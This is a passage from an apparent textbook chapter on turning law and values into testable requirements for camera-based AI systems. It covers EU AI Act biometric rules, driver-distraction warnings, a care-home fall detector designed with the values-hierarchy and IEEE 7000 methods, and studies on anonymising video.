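For remote biometric identification, the AI Act goes beyond general duties and prescribes particular functions. The European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of the official online edition of the Act, gives the minimum contents of the system's automatic log:

- the start and end, with date and time, of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
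- the identity of the people who verified the results

An engineer could easily turn most of this into database fields, but the meaning of "match" is uncertain. If it means every score above the decision threshold, the log must keep a picture of every person who set off a false alert. In the earlier example with 50,000 passers-by, that meant from two or three people to about 60, depending on the threshold. If it means only the matches that a person has confirmed, the log would be shorter but would leave out most of the system's mistakes, which an investigator would want to see. The broader reading seems safer, because the log also has to help people identify risks and monitor the system. It still allows the system to delete the faces of everyone who matched nobody.

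Article 14(5) also bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*). EU or member state law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. A recital to the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the requirement easier to meet, since one of the two people can be the operator and it may be enough for the system to log both checks.

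At the fair, two stewards with different logins would each have to press "confirm" before the system sent anyone to the gate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the system gives nine correct alerts and 50 false ones in a day, and that each steward makes the wrong call one time in ten. With one steward, about five families would be wrongly stopped and about eight children found. With two stewards deciding independently, there would be one wrongful stop every two days, and about seven children found each day. This trade-off between protecting families and finding lost children may be one reason the Act lets legislators waive the second check for the police.

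In practice, two stewards would not be fully independent, because a child who looks very much like the one in the photograph would fool them both. They would be even less independent if one could see the other's answer. The word "separately" does not clearly rule that out, but a designer can prevent it by hiding each steward's answer until both have decided.

### A driver's gaze in degrees and seconds

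The European rules on distracted drivers are much more exact. Distraction plays a part in an estimated 10% to 30% of road crashes in Europe, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023). The rules applied to new types of vehicle from July 2024 and to all new vehicles from 7 July 2026, with later dates for some small-series models. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) lists the distraction warning among the systems that all new cars and vans must now have. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* reports that the driver-facing camera is the most contentious of the new requirements.

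The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) divide what the driver can see into three areas, measured from a fixed point that represents the driver's eyes. The first covers the roof and anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right. The second covers the windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10 degrees around them. The third, which counts as the distraction area, is whatever remains below a plane that slopes 30 degrees downwards, where a phone in the lap would be. The car must warn a driver who looks there for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. In difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared, both limits can be 1.5 seconds longer.

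These limits mean that the car travels the following distances before it has to give a warning:

| Speed | Time limit | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 s | 33 m |
| 49 km/h | 6 s | 82 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 126 m |

A driver at 49 km/h can look at a phone for 33 metres further than a driver at 50 km/h, because the rule sets a shorter time limit at the higher speed. No theory of road safety would justify that jump, but the rule is simple enough for a tester to check with a stopwatch. Manufacturers are free to apply the shorter limit at lower speeds too.

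The approval test covers 14 places where a driver might look, such as the left knee, the glove box and the gear shifter. For each place that exists in the vehicle, a test driver looks there at a speed between 20 and 35 km/h and again between 50 and 65 km/h, and waits for the warning. The test allows half a second for measurement error. If no warning comes, the testers can repeat the measurement twice. It counts as a failure only if the system misses both times, and one failure is enough for the whole system to fail the test.

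The test is fairly lenient because it allows repeats. A system that randomly missed one long glance in ten would fail a measurement only if it missed three times in a row, which has a probability of one in a thousand. It would pass all 28 measurements about 97% of the time. Misses are unlikely to be random, however, and the test is better at catching a type of glance that the system misses every time.

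By default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. Manufacturers have to cover other drivers in their documentation, with evidence from repeated tests that the system works for a representative part of the EU's driving population. An authority reviews this documentation, but the pass-or-fail test does not by default check whether the system works for drivers with beards or glasses.

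The rules cover false alerts in even less detail. The designer must "minimise" them under real driving conditions, but the rules set no numerical limit and the test does not count them. A system that sounded an alarm after every one-second glance at the speedometer would pass, but the driver would probably switch it off. The rules allow this, although the system comes back on each time the car starts.

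The privacy requirements, by contrast, are definite. The system can use camera images, but it must not identify anyone in the vehicle. The parent law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), forbids the system to record continuously or keep anything beyond what its purpose needs. It also requires immediate deletion after processing and forbids access by third parties "at any time", so an insurer cannot buy the data to set premiums. A tester can check these limits by examining what the system stores and sends. The United States Congress likewise protected privacy by requiring airport body scanners to show a generic figure instead of the passenger's body.

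The numbers may come to apply well beyond Europe. In March 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the European one (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2025).

### Words that someone has to fill in

The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European human rights law allows interference with privacy only if it is proportionate. An engineer cannot test for "necessary", "appropriate" or "proportionate" until somebody specifies what they require in practice.

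Some requirements come from courts and regulators. In 2019 the Court of Justice considered cameras that the owners of a Romanian apartment building had installed in its common areas after burglaries and vandalism. An entry system with an intercom and magnetic cards had not stopped them. The court held that whoever runs such cameras must consider, for example, whether it is enough to run them at night or outside working hours, and must block or obscure areas where surveillance is unnecessary. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, advised in its guidelines on video devices that operators should in most cases erase footage after a few days, and that they need stronger reasons the longer they keep it, especially beyond 72 hours.

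Lawyers usually break proportionality down into four questions: whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the remaining intrusion. Finding lost children is a legitimate aim. Whether the cameras help depends on where they are. A camera so high above the bandstand that each face is only a few pixels wide fails the second question, because it intrudes on everyone in view without helping to find a child.

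Most of the requirements come from the search for less intrusive measures. The city could give children wristbands with a parent's phone number and tell the stewards at the gates to look out for a child on her own. If that works as well as face matching, face matching is not necessary. But suppose a trial shows that wristbands reunite most families, while a few children take theirs off and wander out of a gate. Face matching would then be needed only at the gates and only while a child is missing. Four cameras at the gates would be enough, instead of the twenty across the fairground in the first plan. If children are missing for a total of 90 minutes in a 12-hour day, and people leave at a steady rate, the system would compare about 6,000 faces instead of 50,000.

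The same reasoning applies to retention. Four cameras running for 12 hours produce 48 hours of video. The city does not need it once the child is back with her parents, except for the moments around each alert, which a family might want as evidence for a complaint. Even 60 alerts, at ten seconds each, come to only ten minutes. The resulting requirements might read:

- Face matching runs only while the control room has an open case for a missing child, and stops within ten seconds of its closing the case.
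- Cameras cover the four exits, with a permanent mask over the street and the flats behind them.
- The system stores ten seconds of video around each alert, erases it after 72 hours unless someone has complained, and stores no other video.

The last requirement will need an exception. Once the logging duty applies, the system must also keep the input data behind each match, and the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The engineer could keep a single frame in a restricted log and still erase the video.

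Whether the benefit justifies comparing 6,000 faces probably depends on how many children the wristbands miss and how dangerous the road outside is, but there is no formula for how many comparisons protecting one child would justify. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* addresses a similar difficulty in the Act by proposing tests for "appropriate" risk reduction. It draws on the "reasonably practicable" approach of safety regulation and adjusts precautions to how severe and how uncertain the risk is. These tests help to rule out extremes, but two sensible people could still apply them to the fair and disagree.

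### Late standards and new dates

The EU planned for technical standards to supply the detail on accuracy. A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. The programme of CEN and CENELEC, two of these bodies, includes a draft on evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems.

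The standards are late, and this delayed the law itself. The high-risk requirements, including those on logs, human oversight and accuracy, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them, citing the delayed standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. The timetable as of December 2026 is:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original Article 5 bans |
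| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

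The duties concerning the log and the two stewards therefore do not apply to anyone yet. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new units of the same model. A shopping centre could buy a face-matching system in January 2028 and avoid the two-person check if the supplier had sold the first unit of that model in November 2027. The city's system would have to comply by August 2030 in any case, because the exemption for public authorities ends then.

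A finished standard on evaluation could specify how to measure a detection rate, on what sort of images and with how many people. It would still leave open the hardest choice, which is what decision threshold makes a system's accuracy "appropriate". Choosing a threshold means deciding whether missed children or wrongful stops matter more.

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft, that the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies, private organisations where consumer groups and civil society have little influence. Engineers from large suppliers hold the position there that the police held in the council meeting. For a designer, a standard is therefore good evidence of how to measure accuracy, but much weaker evidence of how much accuracy the people on camera are owed.

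### Whether software can contain the law

Some legal scholars think that the whole project of turning law into requirements promises too much. Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes made the case in *Privacy Regulation Cannot Be Hardcoded* (2014). They were responding to the idea, then on its way into the GDPR, that designers should build data protection into their systems. The core of the argument can be put like this:

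1. Data protection law relies on open terms such as "necessary", whose meaning depends on the situation.
2. To put such a term into software, a programmer has to fix one interpretation in advance.
3. Situations will arise that the programmer did not foresee, and courts will go on developing the law.
4. So software that follows its programmed rule perfectly can still break the law.

Koops and Leenes concluded that data protection by design should not mean enforcing legal rules through code. They thought it more productive to foster the right mindset in the people who develop and run the systems.

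Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, goes further and treats the openness of legal language as a protection. Because people can read a rule in more than one way, a person can argue in court that it means something different in their case. Software applies one reading and leaves no room for the argument. If the fair's gates locked automatically whenever a child matched a photograph on the watchlist, a father taking his own daughter home would have nobody to persuade. If a steward received an alert instead, the father could explain, and he could complain later if the steward did not listen. Hildebrandt's alternative, "legal protection by design", means building systems so that the people subject to them can still contest what happens.

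The argument is sound, but it applies to some rules much more than to others. Checking whether 3.5 seconds have passed, or whether a log contains the name of the database, doesn't require a judge. The argument applies more to open terms such as "necessary", but a system that stores video must either erase it at some point or keep it forever, and either choice interprets the term. If the specification leaves the term out, a programmer will pick the number without telling anyone. It is better to write down the 72-hour limit, the reason for it and the name of the person who can change it, so that a court or a complainant has something definite to challenge.

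Human judgement also has faults. In the Bridges case of 2020, the English Court of Appeal objected that South Wales Police's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. A fixed limit in software would have reduced that discretion. It is probably sensible to let software enforce the outer limits, such as a ban on matching without an open case, and to leave decisions about individual people to someone who can listen to them.

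The objection still holds in part, because a tester can show that the system erases every clip on time but not that 72 hours was a correct reading of the law. The test for deleting templates had the same limit.

### Lawful systems that are still wrong

A system can also satisfy every correct reading of the law and still treat people badly. The ban on emotion recognition does not cover customers, so a shop that met the other requirements could lawfully use a camera to find shoppers who look miserable and send a salesman to each. The shopping centre that bought its face-matching system in January 2028 would be within the law if a guard threw out the wrong person without a second opinion. That person's complaint would be just as good as if the supplier had sold its first unit a month later and the law had required one.

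One answer is that law deserves more deference than this suggests. A parliament has some claim to speak for a whole population, including the people who never attend a workshop, while a designer acting on private ethics has no such claim. This is a good reason to obey a law one would have written differently. It is a weak reason to do only what the law requires. Legislators leave many things unregulated because they lack time or votes, or because the standards are late. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "soft ethics" for the question of what people ought to do beyond complying with existing rules, and most of a designer's moral decisions about the fair would fall under it.

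A specification should therefore record where each requirement came from. For example, two suppliers might both have built in the two-person check by the summer of 2026. If one had recorded only "AI Act, Article 14(5)" as the source, the postponement would have allowed it in July to remove the check for at least 16 months without contradicting its documents. If the other had also recorded that "stewards wrongly confirm one false alert in ten", its documents would still have given a reason to keep the check.

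## The steps from a value to a requirement

Van de Poel's values hierarchy is meant to give a reason for every requirement in a specification, so that a requirement like the two-person check does not depend on a legal duty alone. Designers can work through the hierarchy in either direction. To move down from values through norms to requirements, they specify each item by adding detail about the context. To move up, they ask what each item is for, and the answer should be a higher-level norm or value.

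Van de Poel introduced the hierarchy in 2013 with the example of cages for laying hens. Research on hens' natural behaviour had helped to turn animal welfare into norms such as "enough living space". According to Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), that norm became at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, less than a sheet of A4 paper. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* gives 1,100 cm² for the same norm.

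### Why nobody can deduce a requirement

In a deduction, anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. But a farmer can accept that hens need enough space and reject either figure without contradicting himself. Adding the premise "450 cm² is enough" would make the step a deduction, but people could still disagree about that premise. So a good value does not by itself justify the specifications based on it. Each step needs its own defence, and more than one specification may be defensible.

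Van de Poel requires each norm derived from a value to be an appropriate response to that value, and the norms together to be a sufficient one. Suppose a care home plans to put a camera in every bedroom that detects falls and alerts a carer. "Hide the cameras in the lampshades" is an inappropriate response to privacy, because residents would not know a camera was filming them. "Protect the video with a password" is appropriate but insufficient, because a carer with the password could still watch residents undress. The next step, from norms to requirements, specifies where each norm applies, what it aims at and which actions achieve that aim.

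### Three meanings of privacy in one bedroom

Before specifying privacy, the home has to decide what it means by the word, a step Van de Poel calls conceptualisation. Conceptualisation is largely independent of context, whereas specification requires detailed knowledge of the place. The Delft Design for Values Institute article objects that his diagram leaves conceptualisation out, and proposes adding it as a fourth level. The article quotes an example from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum, in which designers protect hospital records by letting staff open only the fields they are authorised to see. A critic who defines privacy as control over information about oneself might reply that only the patient should have access by default.

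Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of informational privacy, using a health app as his example. Each would lead to a different product for the care home.

If privacy means secrecy, other people should know as little as possible about the resident. The camera would analyse each frame on the device and discard it immediately, and the carer's phone would show only "fall, room 12".

If privacy means control over personal information, the resident should decide who learns what about her. The system then needs a screen where she can make her choices, a database to record them and a way to change them later. It may well store video, because she might want her doctor or daughter to have it.

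Nissenbaum's own conception of privacy is contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow in ways that suit its setting. Most people are happy for their doctor, but not their employer, to have their medical data. The care home would have to write down which flows suit the relationship between residents and carers, and the software would enforce those rules.

| Situation | Secrecy | Control | Contextual integrity |
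|---|---|---|---|
| After a fall, the nurse wants to see whether the resident hit her head | No clip exists | Only if the resident has allowed it | Yes, while the nurse is on shift |
| The daughter asks for a live picture and the resident agrees | No | Yes | Doubtful, since carers and visitors would be in the picture too |
| An insurer offers the home a discount for a list of who fell | No | Only for residents who agree | No |
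| A resident with advanced dementia cannot make choices | Works as usual | Someone has to choose for her | Works as usual |

Secrecy is probably the easiest to engineer, but it leaves the nurse unsure whether a resident has a head injury. Control suits residents who can manage their own affairs, but many can't. Contextual integrity works in most of these cases, but it depends on existing customs. In a home where staff have always walked in without knocking, a system that followed that custom would protect very little privacy.

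### The whole hierarchy for one camera

Suppose the home chooses contextual integrity, and adds a shutter to each camera for the sake of the residents' autonomy. Its hierarchy might look like this:

| Value | Norm | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Carers learn of a fall in time to help | The system alerts the carer on duty within 20 seconds for at least 95% of falls | Performers stage 200 falls in a furnished bedroom, half in the dark, and at least 190 produce an alert in time |
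| Safety | Carers keep responding to alerts | The system averages at most one false alert per room per month | Carers check every alert in 40 occupied rooms for a month and count no more than 40 false ones |
| Privacy | Only people caring for the resident see her fall | A ten-second clip opens only for carers on shift in that corridor | A tester tries every other type of login, including the manager's and an off-duty nurse's, and fails each time |
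| Privacy | News of a fall travels only through her carers | The system sends no data outside the building | A technician records all network traffic in a week with 50 staged falls and finds nothing going out |
| Privacy | Nobody keeps pictures once she has had help | The system erases each clip after 24 hours | A technician searches the server and the carers' phones 25 hours after a staged fall and finds no clip |
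| Dignity | Nobody watches a resident wash or use the toilet | The picture includes no part of the bathroom, even with the door open | A tester stands at marked points in the bathroom and appears in no frame |
| Autonomy | A resident can refuse the camera | She can close the shutter from her bed | Ten residents, some with arthritis, each close it unaided, and the picture goes black |

A system that detects exactly 95% of falls would pass the first test about six times in ten, and one that detects 90% would pass about once in a hundred. Performers may also fall more neatly than 85-year-olds do. If the 40 residents have 60 falls a year, the limit on false alerts still allows about eight false alerts for every fall the system detects. The home would have to find out whether carers would keep running to alerts when so many were false.

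As we move back up the table, "for the sake of" can mean different things. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) lists four relations that the phrase covers. Restricting the clips is a means of keeping information about a fall among carers. Prompt alerts are a goal that contributes to safety. The shutter enables a resident to refuse but does not cause them to. The limit on false alerts removes the obstacle of a carer who has stopped responding.

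Asking what each requirement is for also exposes requirements that nobody at the home wanted. For example, the supplier's draft might require the system to store each resident's gait data for a year. If the supplier wants the data to train its next product, the home can strike the requirement out.

### Starting from human rights

Aizenberg and van den Hoven start from the values behind the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They put dignity at the top of the hierarchy, with freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life below it. The people a home consults might otherwise put convenience at the top. Stakeholders then work out what each value requires in their setting. Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat the rights as moral and social values and set case law aside, so the requirements can go further than the law.

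Dignity is hard to specify directly, so one approach is to identify what violates it. The philosopher Moshe Halbertal describes three categories of violation. The first is humiliation, which includes losing control over how one appears to others. Care home staff would humiliate a resident in this way if they passed round a clip of the resident on the floor. The second is instrumentalisation, which means treating a person merely as a means, as a supplier might if it used residents' falls to improve its software. The third is rejecting what a person has to contribute. A home would come close to this if it stopped asking residents how they were because the cameras already supplied data.

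Aizenberg and van den Hoven also recommend separating the goal of an activity from the practice around it. For example, a robot could lift a patient out of bed at the right angle and speed, but when a carer does it, the carer and patient also build a relationship, and the patient may later be more honest about symptoms. Similarly, a camera in the care home finds a fallen resident sooner than a carer who looks in every two hours at night, but it can't sit for five minutes with someone who is unable to sleep. This suggests an eighth requirement, that the home keep as many night rounds as before. A tester can check this by comparing the staff rotas.

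Starting from rights partly answers Manders-Huits's objection that value sensitive design cannot tell values from preferences, since dignity does not depend on what the residents' families currently want. Aizenberg and van den Hoven accept that other cultures might choose other values. Starting from rights also does not make the later steps deductive, since two homes could both begin with dignity and disagree about whether to allow cameras in bedrooms.

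### Rules that a program can check

Readers have to infer how the columns of a table like the one above are linked. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) formalizes these links with rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C", an idea from the philosopher John Searle. Its example is software that advises a bank on mortgages. From the customer's point of view, revealing only what the tax agency already has counts as respecting privacy, so the requirement is that only data of that type enters the system.

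Writing such rules is the interpretation stage. In the observation stage, a program or a tester monitors what goes into the system and what comes out, and compares both with the requirements. Nobody has to understand the inside of the model, so the method works for neural networks too. For the care home, two of the rules might be:

- In a bedroom, "only carers on shift open the clip" *and* "the clip is gone after 24 hours" *and* "no data leaves the building" together count as respecting privacy.
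- In this home, having one's name on tonight's rota for the corridor counts as being a carer on shift.

With the second rule, a program can check every opening of a clip against the rota. Each rule includes its context, so the home can write different rules for the dining room, where everybody sees a fall anyway. It can also replace the first rule with one based on control, such as "the resident has allowed this viewer", and run it over the same log. If a nurse on shift opened the clip of a resident who had refused, the original rule would pass the event and the new one would flag it. The home would then know that the disagreement was about the meaning of privacy and that nobody had misread the log.

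Such rules can fail in unexpected circumstances. Aler Tubella and colleagues consider capping mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate, which may work well until that rate, and so the cap, falls to zero. Monitoring inputs and outputs also misses whatever happens elsewhere. If a nurse shows a colleague the clip on her phone, the log records only the nurse's permitted viewing.

In *Let it RAIN for Social Good*, Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum (2022), two of whom had helped to develop the Glass-Box, criticise it for focusing on measurable requirements and for making experts repeat the interpretation for every system. Their alternative stores norms for reuse. Each norm connects a feature of the technology, a value and a group of people, so the norms already stored for passive recording and vulnerable users also apply to a new product that involves both. Some norms come with automatic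 tests and others with questions for people to answer. The score for each category is the worst score within it, so a supplier cannot offset a serious failure with good scores elsewhere. For example, a fall detector whose clips the manager could open would still score badly if its encryption were excellent.

### IEEE 7000 and value-based engineering

Companies that want a procedure can follow IEEE 7000-2021, a standard that the engineers' association IEEE published for organisations of every size (IEEE, 2021). Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* lists its four main processes: exploring the context, eliciting and ranking values, identifying ethical value requirements, and risk-based design. A further process manages transparency. The standard's central method is value-based engineering, which Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) describe in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE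 7000™*. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.

In the first process, the team describes where the system will operate, whom it will affect and which other companies' services it relies on. This is difficult for computer vision, because the same algorithm might be used to detect cancer or guide military drones. Spiekermann and Winkler's *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) cites Project Maven, in which Google's engineers were unpleasantly surprised to learn that their general vision technology was intended for military use. The article recommends starting the analysis no later than when a team trains a system for a known industry. For the fall detector, that would be when the supplier first collects video of people falling.

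The team then asks stakeholders about the system's good and bad consequences, its effects on people's character, and which values they would want everyone to protect. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, and a fourth draws on the local culture's tradition. Spiekermann and Winkler warn against starting from a ready-made list of values. Students in Vienna analysed a system that tracks older customers' locations in a fashion shop. The group that had read such a list named privacy as the most important issue. The group that had no list and talked to customers in the shop chose helpfulness, because customers would share their location in return for quick service. The setting may have influenced this result, since people waiting for an assistant are likely to want quick service. Under the standard, privacy can still be considered when the organisation ranks the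 values, because the ranking has to take account of laws and existing guidelines.

An ethical value requirement is what the organisation or the system must do to serve a value. For informed consent, the requirement might be that information is "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople", ideally with a testable threshold. The team records each requirement in a numbered value register, which links it to the value it serves and the system requirements derived from it. Many ethical value requirements have nothing to do with software. For example, a help button in the shop's app is useless without enough staff to answer.

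In risk-based design, the team works out what could stop each requirement from being met and adds a control against it. At the care home, a nurse might leave her phone unlocked on a trolley, which threatens the requirement that only carers on shift open the clip. The control could be a phone that locks itself after 30 seconds. Where a failure could harm someone's life or health, or breach an important law, as it could with a camera in a bedroom, the team also has to judge how bad the damage would be and choose stronger controls accordingly.

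Some teams that use value-based engineering are also expected to conclude that they should not build the product. At a lecture by Van de Poel, someone asked whether designers who cared about hens should be designing cages at all, and he acknowledged that his approach does not cover that question.

### What the method changed

The best-documented application was at a telemedicine start-up in Vienna. The company planned to let patients talk by video to a doctor, who would refer them to specialists that other doctors had ranked highly. Its business plan mentioned 12 values. Spiekermann and Winkler report that stakeholder representatives found 214 possible negative effects and 253 positive ones, which took several days to sort into 14 core values. Their later article gives 54 negative and 63 positive effects for what seems to be the same company, perhaps because it counts each idea once. The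 question about consequences produced the most ideas, and the question about character produced the most original ones, such as the worry that doctors would become competitive and dishonest if they ranked each other.

The researchers recommended rebuilding the service around doctors sharing knowledge. The chief executive chose equal access for patients instead and did not want to hear that the ranking could cause distrust. He gave up the ranking after another year of talks with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate. The method had identified a serious problem about a year before the company accepted it. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that the analysis has to come early, while managers are still willing to change the purpose of the product.

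The method went better with UNICEF's Yoma, a platform for young people. In an interview with the method's main developer, Yoma's chief technology officer estimated that it brought an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and said he would use it again, but this is only one person's estimate. Spiekermann and Winkler also write that the approach detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. Finding more harms is a good start, but these comparisons are between lists of ideas and don't show whether the finished products treat people any better. Neither product is a vision system.

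### When every test passes

Suppose the fall detector passes all eight tests and goes into use. An 84-year-old resident dislikes having a lens above her bed and closes the shutter every evening. The night carer kindly says that the staff worry when they can't tell whether she has fallen. So she leaves the shutter open and starts undressing in the bathroom, where the floor is tiled and the camera has no view. She now has less privacy and is probably less safe, but the system still meets every requirement in the table.

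Tracing the shutter back to its purpose, her freedom to refuse, reveals part of the fault. The shutter only gives her a way to refuse, and the test shows only that she can close it. The conception of privacy is also at fault, because secrecy, control and contextual integrity all concern information, and the system has handled the information about her correctly. A lens above a bed raises the same problem as Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera. Van de Poel mentions that people found the glasses intrusive even when they were not recording, so the designers had to consider spatial privacy as well.

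A defender of the hierarchy could rightly say that the home's norms were insufficient, and so the specification was inadequate by Van de Poel's own standard. But the home could not have learned this from the table. If it added the norm "no carer discourages a resident from closing the shutter", something else would turn out to be missing later. Van de Poel therefore wants designers to test whether prototypes realise the intended values, and to keep monitoring the product afterwards. Formal rules would not have helped, because a counts-as checker would have passed every night on which the resident undressed in the bathroom. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a system can represent the content of human norms, in text or formally, and still not be aligned with them.

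### What nobody can count

Omissions like this may be systematic. Requirements need tests, countable things are easier to test, and a team short of time works on what is tested. The team would then reduce privacy in the care home to erasure times and failed logins, and leave out the feeling of being watched because it has no unit of measurement.

*Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, June 2026) similarly criticizes software quality models, which describe properties such as security and usability. A system can have all the specified properties and still fail to uphold the values behind them. For instance, a simplified interface may be more usable but exclude people who depended on the information the designers removed.

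Herrmann and colleagues make almost the opposite criticism of value sensitive design. They consider it good at eliciting values but say it lacks concrete mechanisms for turning them into system properties, so the values stay largely qualitative. They also find the principles in ethics frameworks hard to translate into system behaviour. This criticism and the earlier one are hard to answer together, because any mechanism that ties a value to behaviour has to pick out something observable and leave out the rest. Herrmann and colleagues try to answer both by proposing explicit values that designers can trace through the system, and measurements of its behaviour alongside surveys and interviews with the people affected. They also want stakeholders to be able to revise the values after deployment. They leave applying these proposals to a real system for future work.

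The criticism that value sensitive design gives too little guidance seems fair for its original form, but it is less fair for its successors, which Herrmann and colleagues do not discuss. Among these, the value register already traces values to requirements and the Glass-Box checks behaviour.

The objection about measurement is harder to answer. Spiekermann and Winkler concede that many values cannot be measured, and recommend collecting people's accounts of their experience with the system. They also suggest measuring a company's "ethical maturity" by how many core values its design addresses, with the register as proof of good intentions. This second suggestion is weak because it counts what is easy to count, and a company could address all fourteen values badly and still get a perfect score.

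A test does not need a number. The home could require that, three months after installation, someone from outside ask each resident what she does differently because of the camera, and that the manager respond in writing to each change the residents report. An auditor can check whether this happened. The interviews would probably identify the woman who undresses in the bathroom, if she was willing to tell a stranger, but they would not measure anyone's dignity.

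## Privacy as a property that can be tested

The care home's privacy tests checked who could open a clip and when the system erased it. They were based on the assumption that anyone who saw a clip would recognise the resident. Engineers often try to prevent this by producing video or figures that others can use without learning who was there.

Suppose a city wants to count the people in its main square so that it can divert visitors before it becomes dangerously full, and a university wants the same video for research. A testable claim that the system protects privacy must specify who the attacker is, what the attacker already has, what the attacker must not find out, and how often the attacker may succeed. One such claim is that a researcher with the released video and a photograph of a woman who was in the square will pick her out no more than 5% of the time. A system could meet that requirement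 and still let a city employee with a password identify her.

### Hiding who is in the picture

The most familiar method is altering the images. In 2023 Amsterdam announced "Blurring as a Service", an algorithm that blurs people and number plates in street images, according to Privacy-Web's *Nieuwe privacy-friendly software toegepast bij toezichtcamera's in Amsterdam* (2023).

In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) tested how blurring faces affects image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers use to train and compare recognition programs. Only three of the 1,000 categories in its main challenge are kinds of people, but 17% of the pictures contain a face. The team found 562,626 faces, blurred them, and trained 15 networks on the result. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.4%, or to 69.1% with grey boxes in place of the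 blur. Accuracy fell much more for objects that people hold or wear against their faces. For masks and harmonicas, it fell by about nine percentage points, even on a lenient measure that allows five guesses. Yang and colleagues also warned that hiding faces gives no formal guarantee of privacy.

Later results on accuracy are similar. *R-LiViT* (2025) trained object detectors on roadside images with and without anonymisation and found no significant difference. One detector's precision score for people went from 37.65 to 37.55. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier research in which hiding faces had little effect on accuracy where they were small but reduced it significantly where they were large and frequent. The city could therefore blur faces in images taken from high above the square with almost no loss of accuracy, but a car maker that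 blurred the driver's face would hide the eyes, which its distraction warning needs.

A person whose face is hidden can still be recognisable. Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Video Anonymization*, anonymised 50 video clips in several ways and attacked the results with recognition software. The software received pictures of a person from the first 40% of an original clip and had to find the same clip among the anonymised ones, using only the last 40% of each. Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. The table shows each attack's success rate in percent. The last column shows how closely an action-recognition program's output on the altered video matched its output on the original.

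| Treatment | Attack by clothing and body | Attack by face | Attack by gait | Action match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 98.4 | 83.0 | – |
| New face | 97.5 | 22.4 | 76.6 | 85.7 |
| Whole person blurred | 78.7 | 68.2 | 61.7 | 55.8 |
| Whole person replaced (the team's method) | 24.5 | 4.9 | 42.6 | 60.7 |
| Whole person filled in grey | 6.1 | 4.1 | 21.3 | 44.8 |

Replacing the face gave no protection against software that identifies people by their clothes and build. Replacing the whole person helped much more, but the replacement has to keep the original gait for the video to be useful for studying behaviour, and many people can still be identified by their gait.

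The grey outlines look safest partly because of how the test worked. The attacker's person detector found only 8% of people once they were shown as grey outlines, and the test counted everyone the detector missed as a failed attack. An attacker who trained a detector on grey outlines would probably do better. *GaitProtector* (2026) points out that a sequence of bare silhouettes still shows a person's way of walking.

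Some privacy guarantees can be verified without showing whether people are still recognisable. *ReGenHuman* (2026) presents a method that guarantees by design that no pixel of the original person reaches the output. An engineer can verify this, but when Chen and colleagues tried to re-identify people in the method's output by clothing and body, they still matched 64% of the clips. In one clip, the replacement people wore the same period dress as the originals. Chen and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so another team should repeat the test. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) counts a face or number plate as protected if blur covers at least 80% of its box. That is a good test of whether the blurring software found the face, but it does not show whether anyone can still recognise the person.

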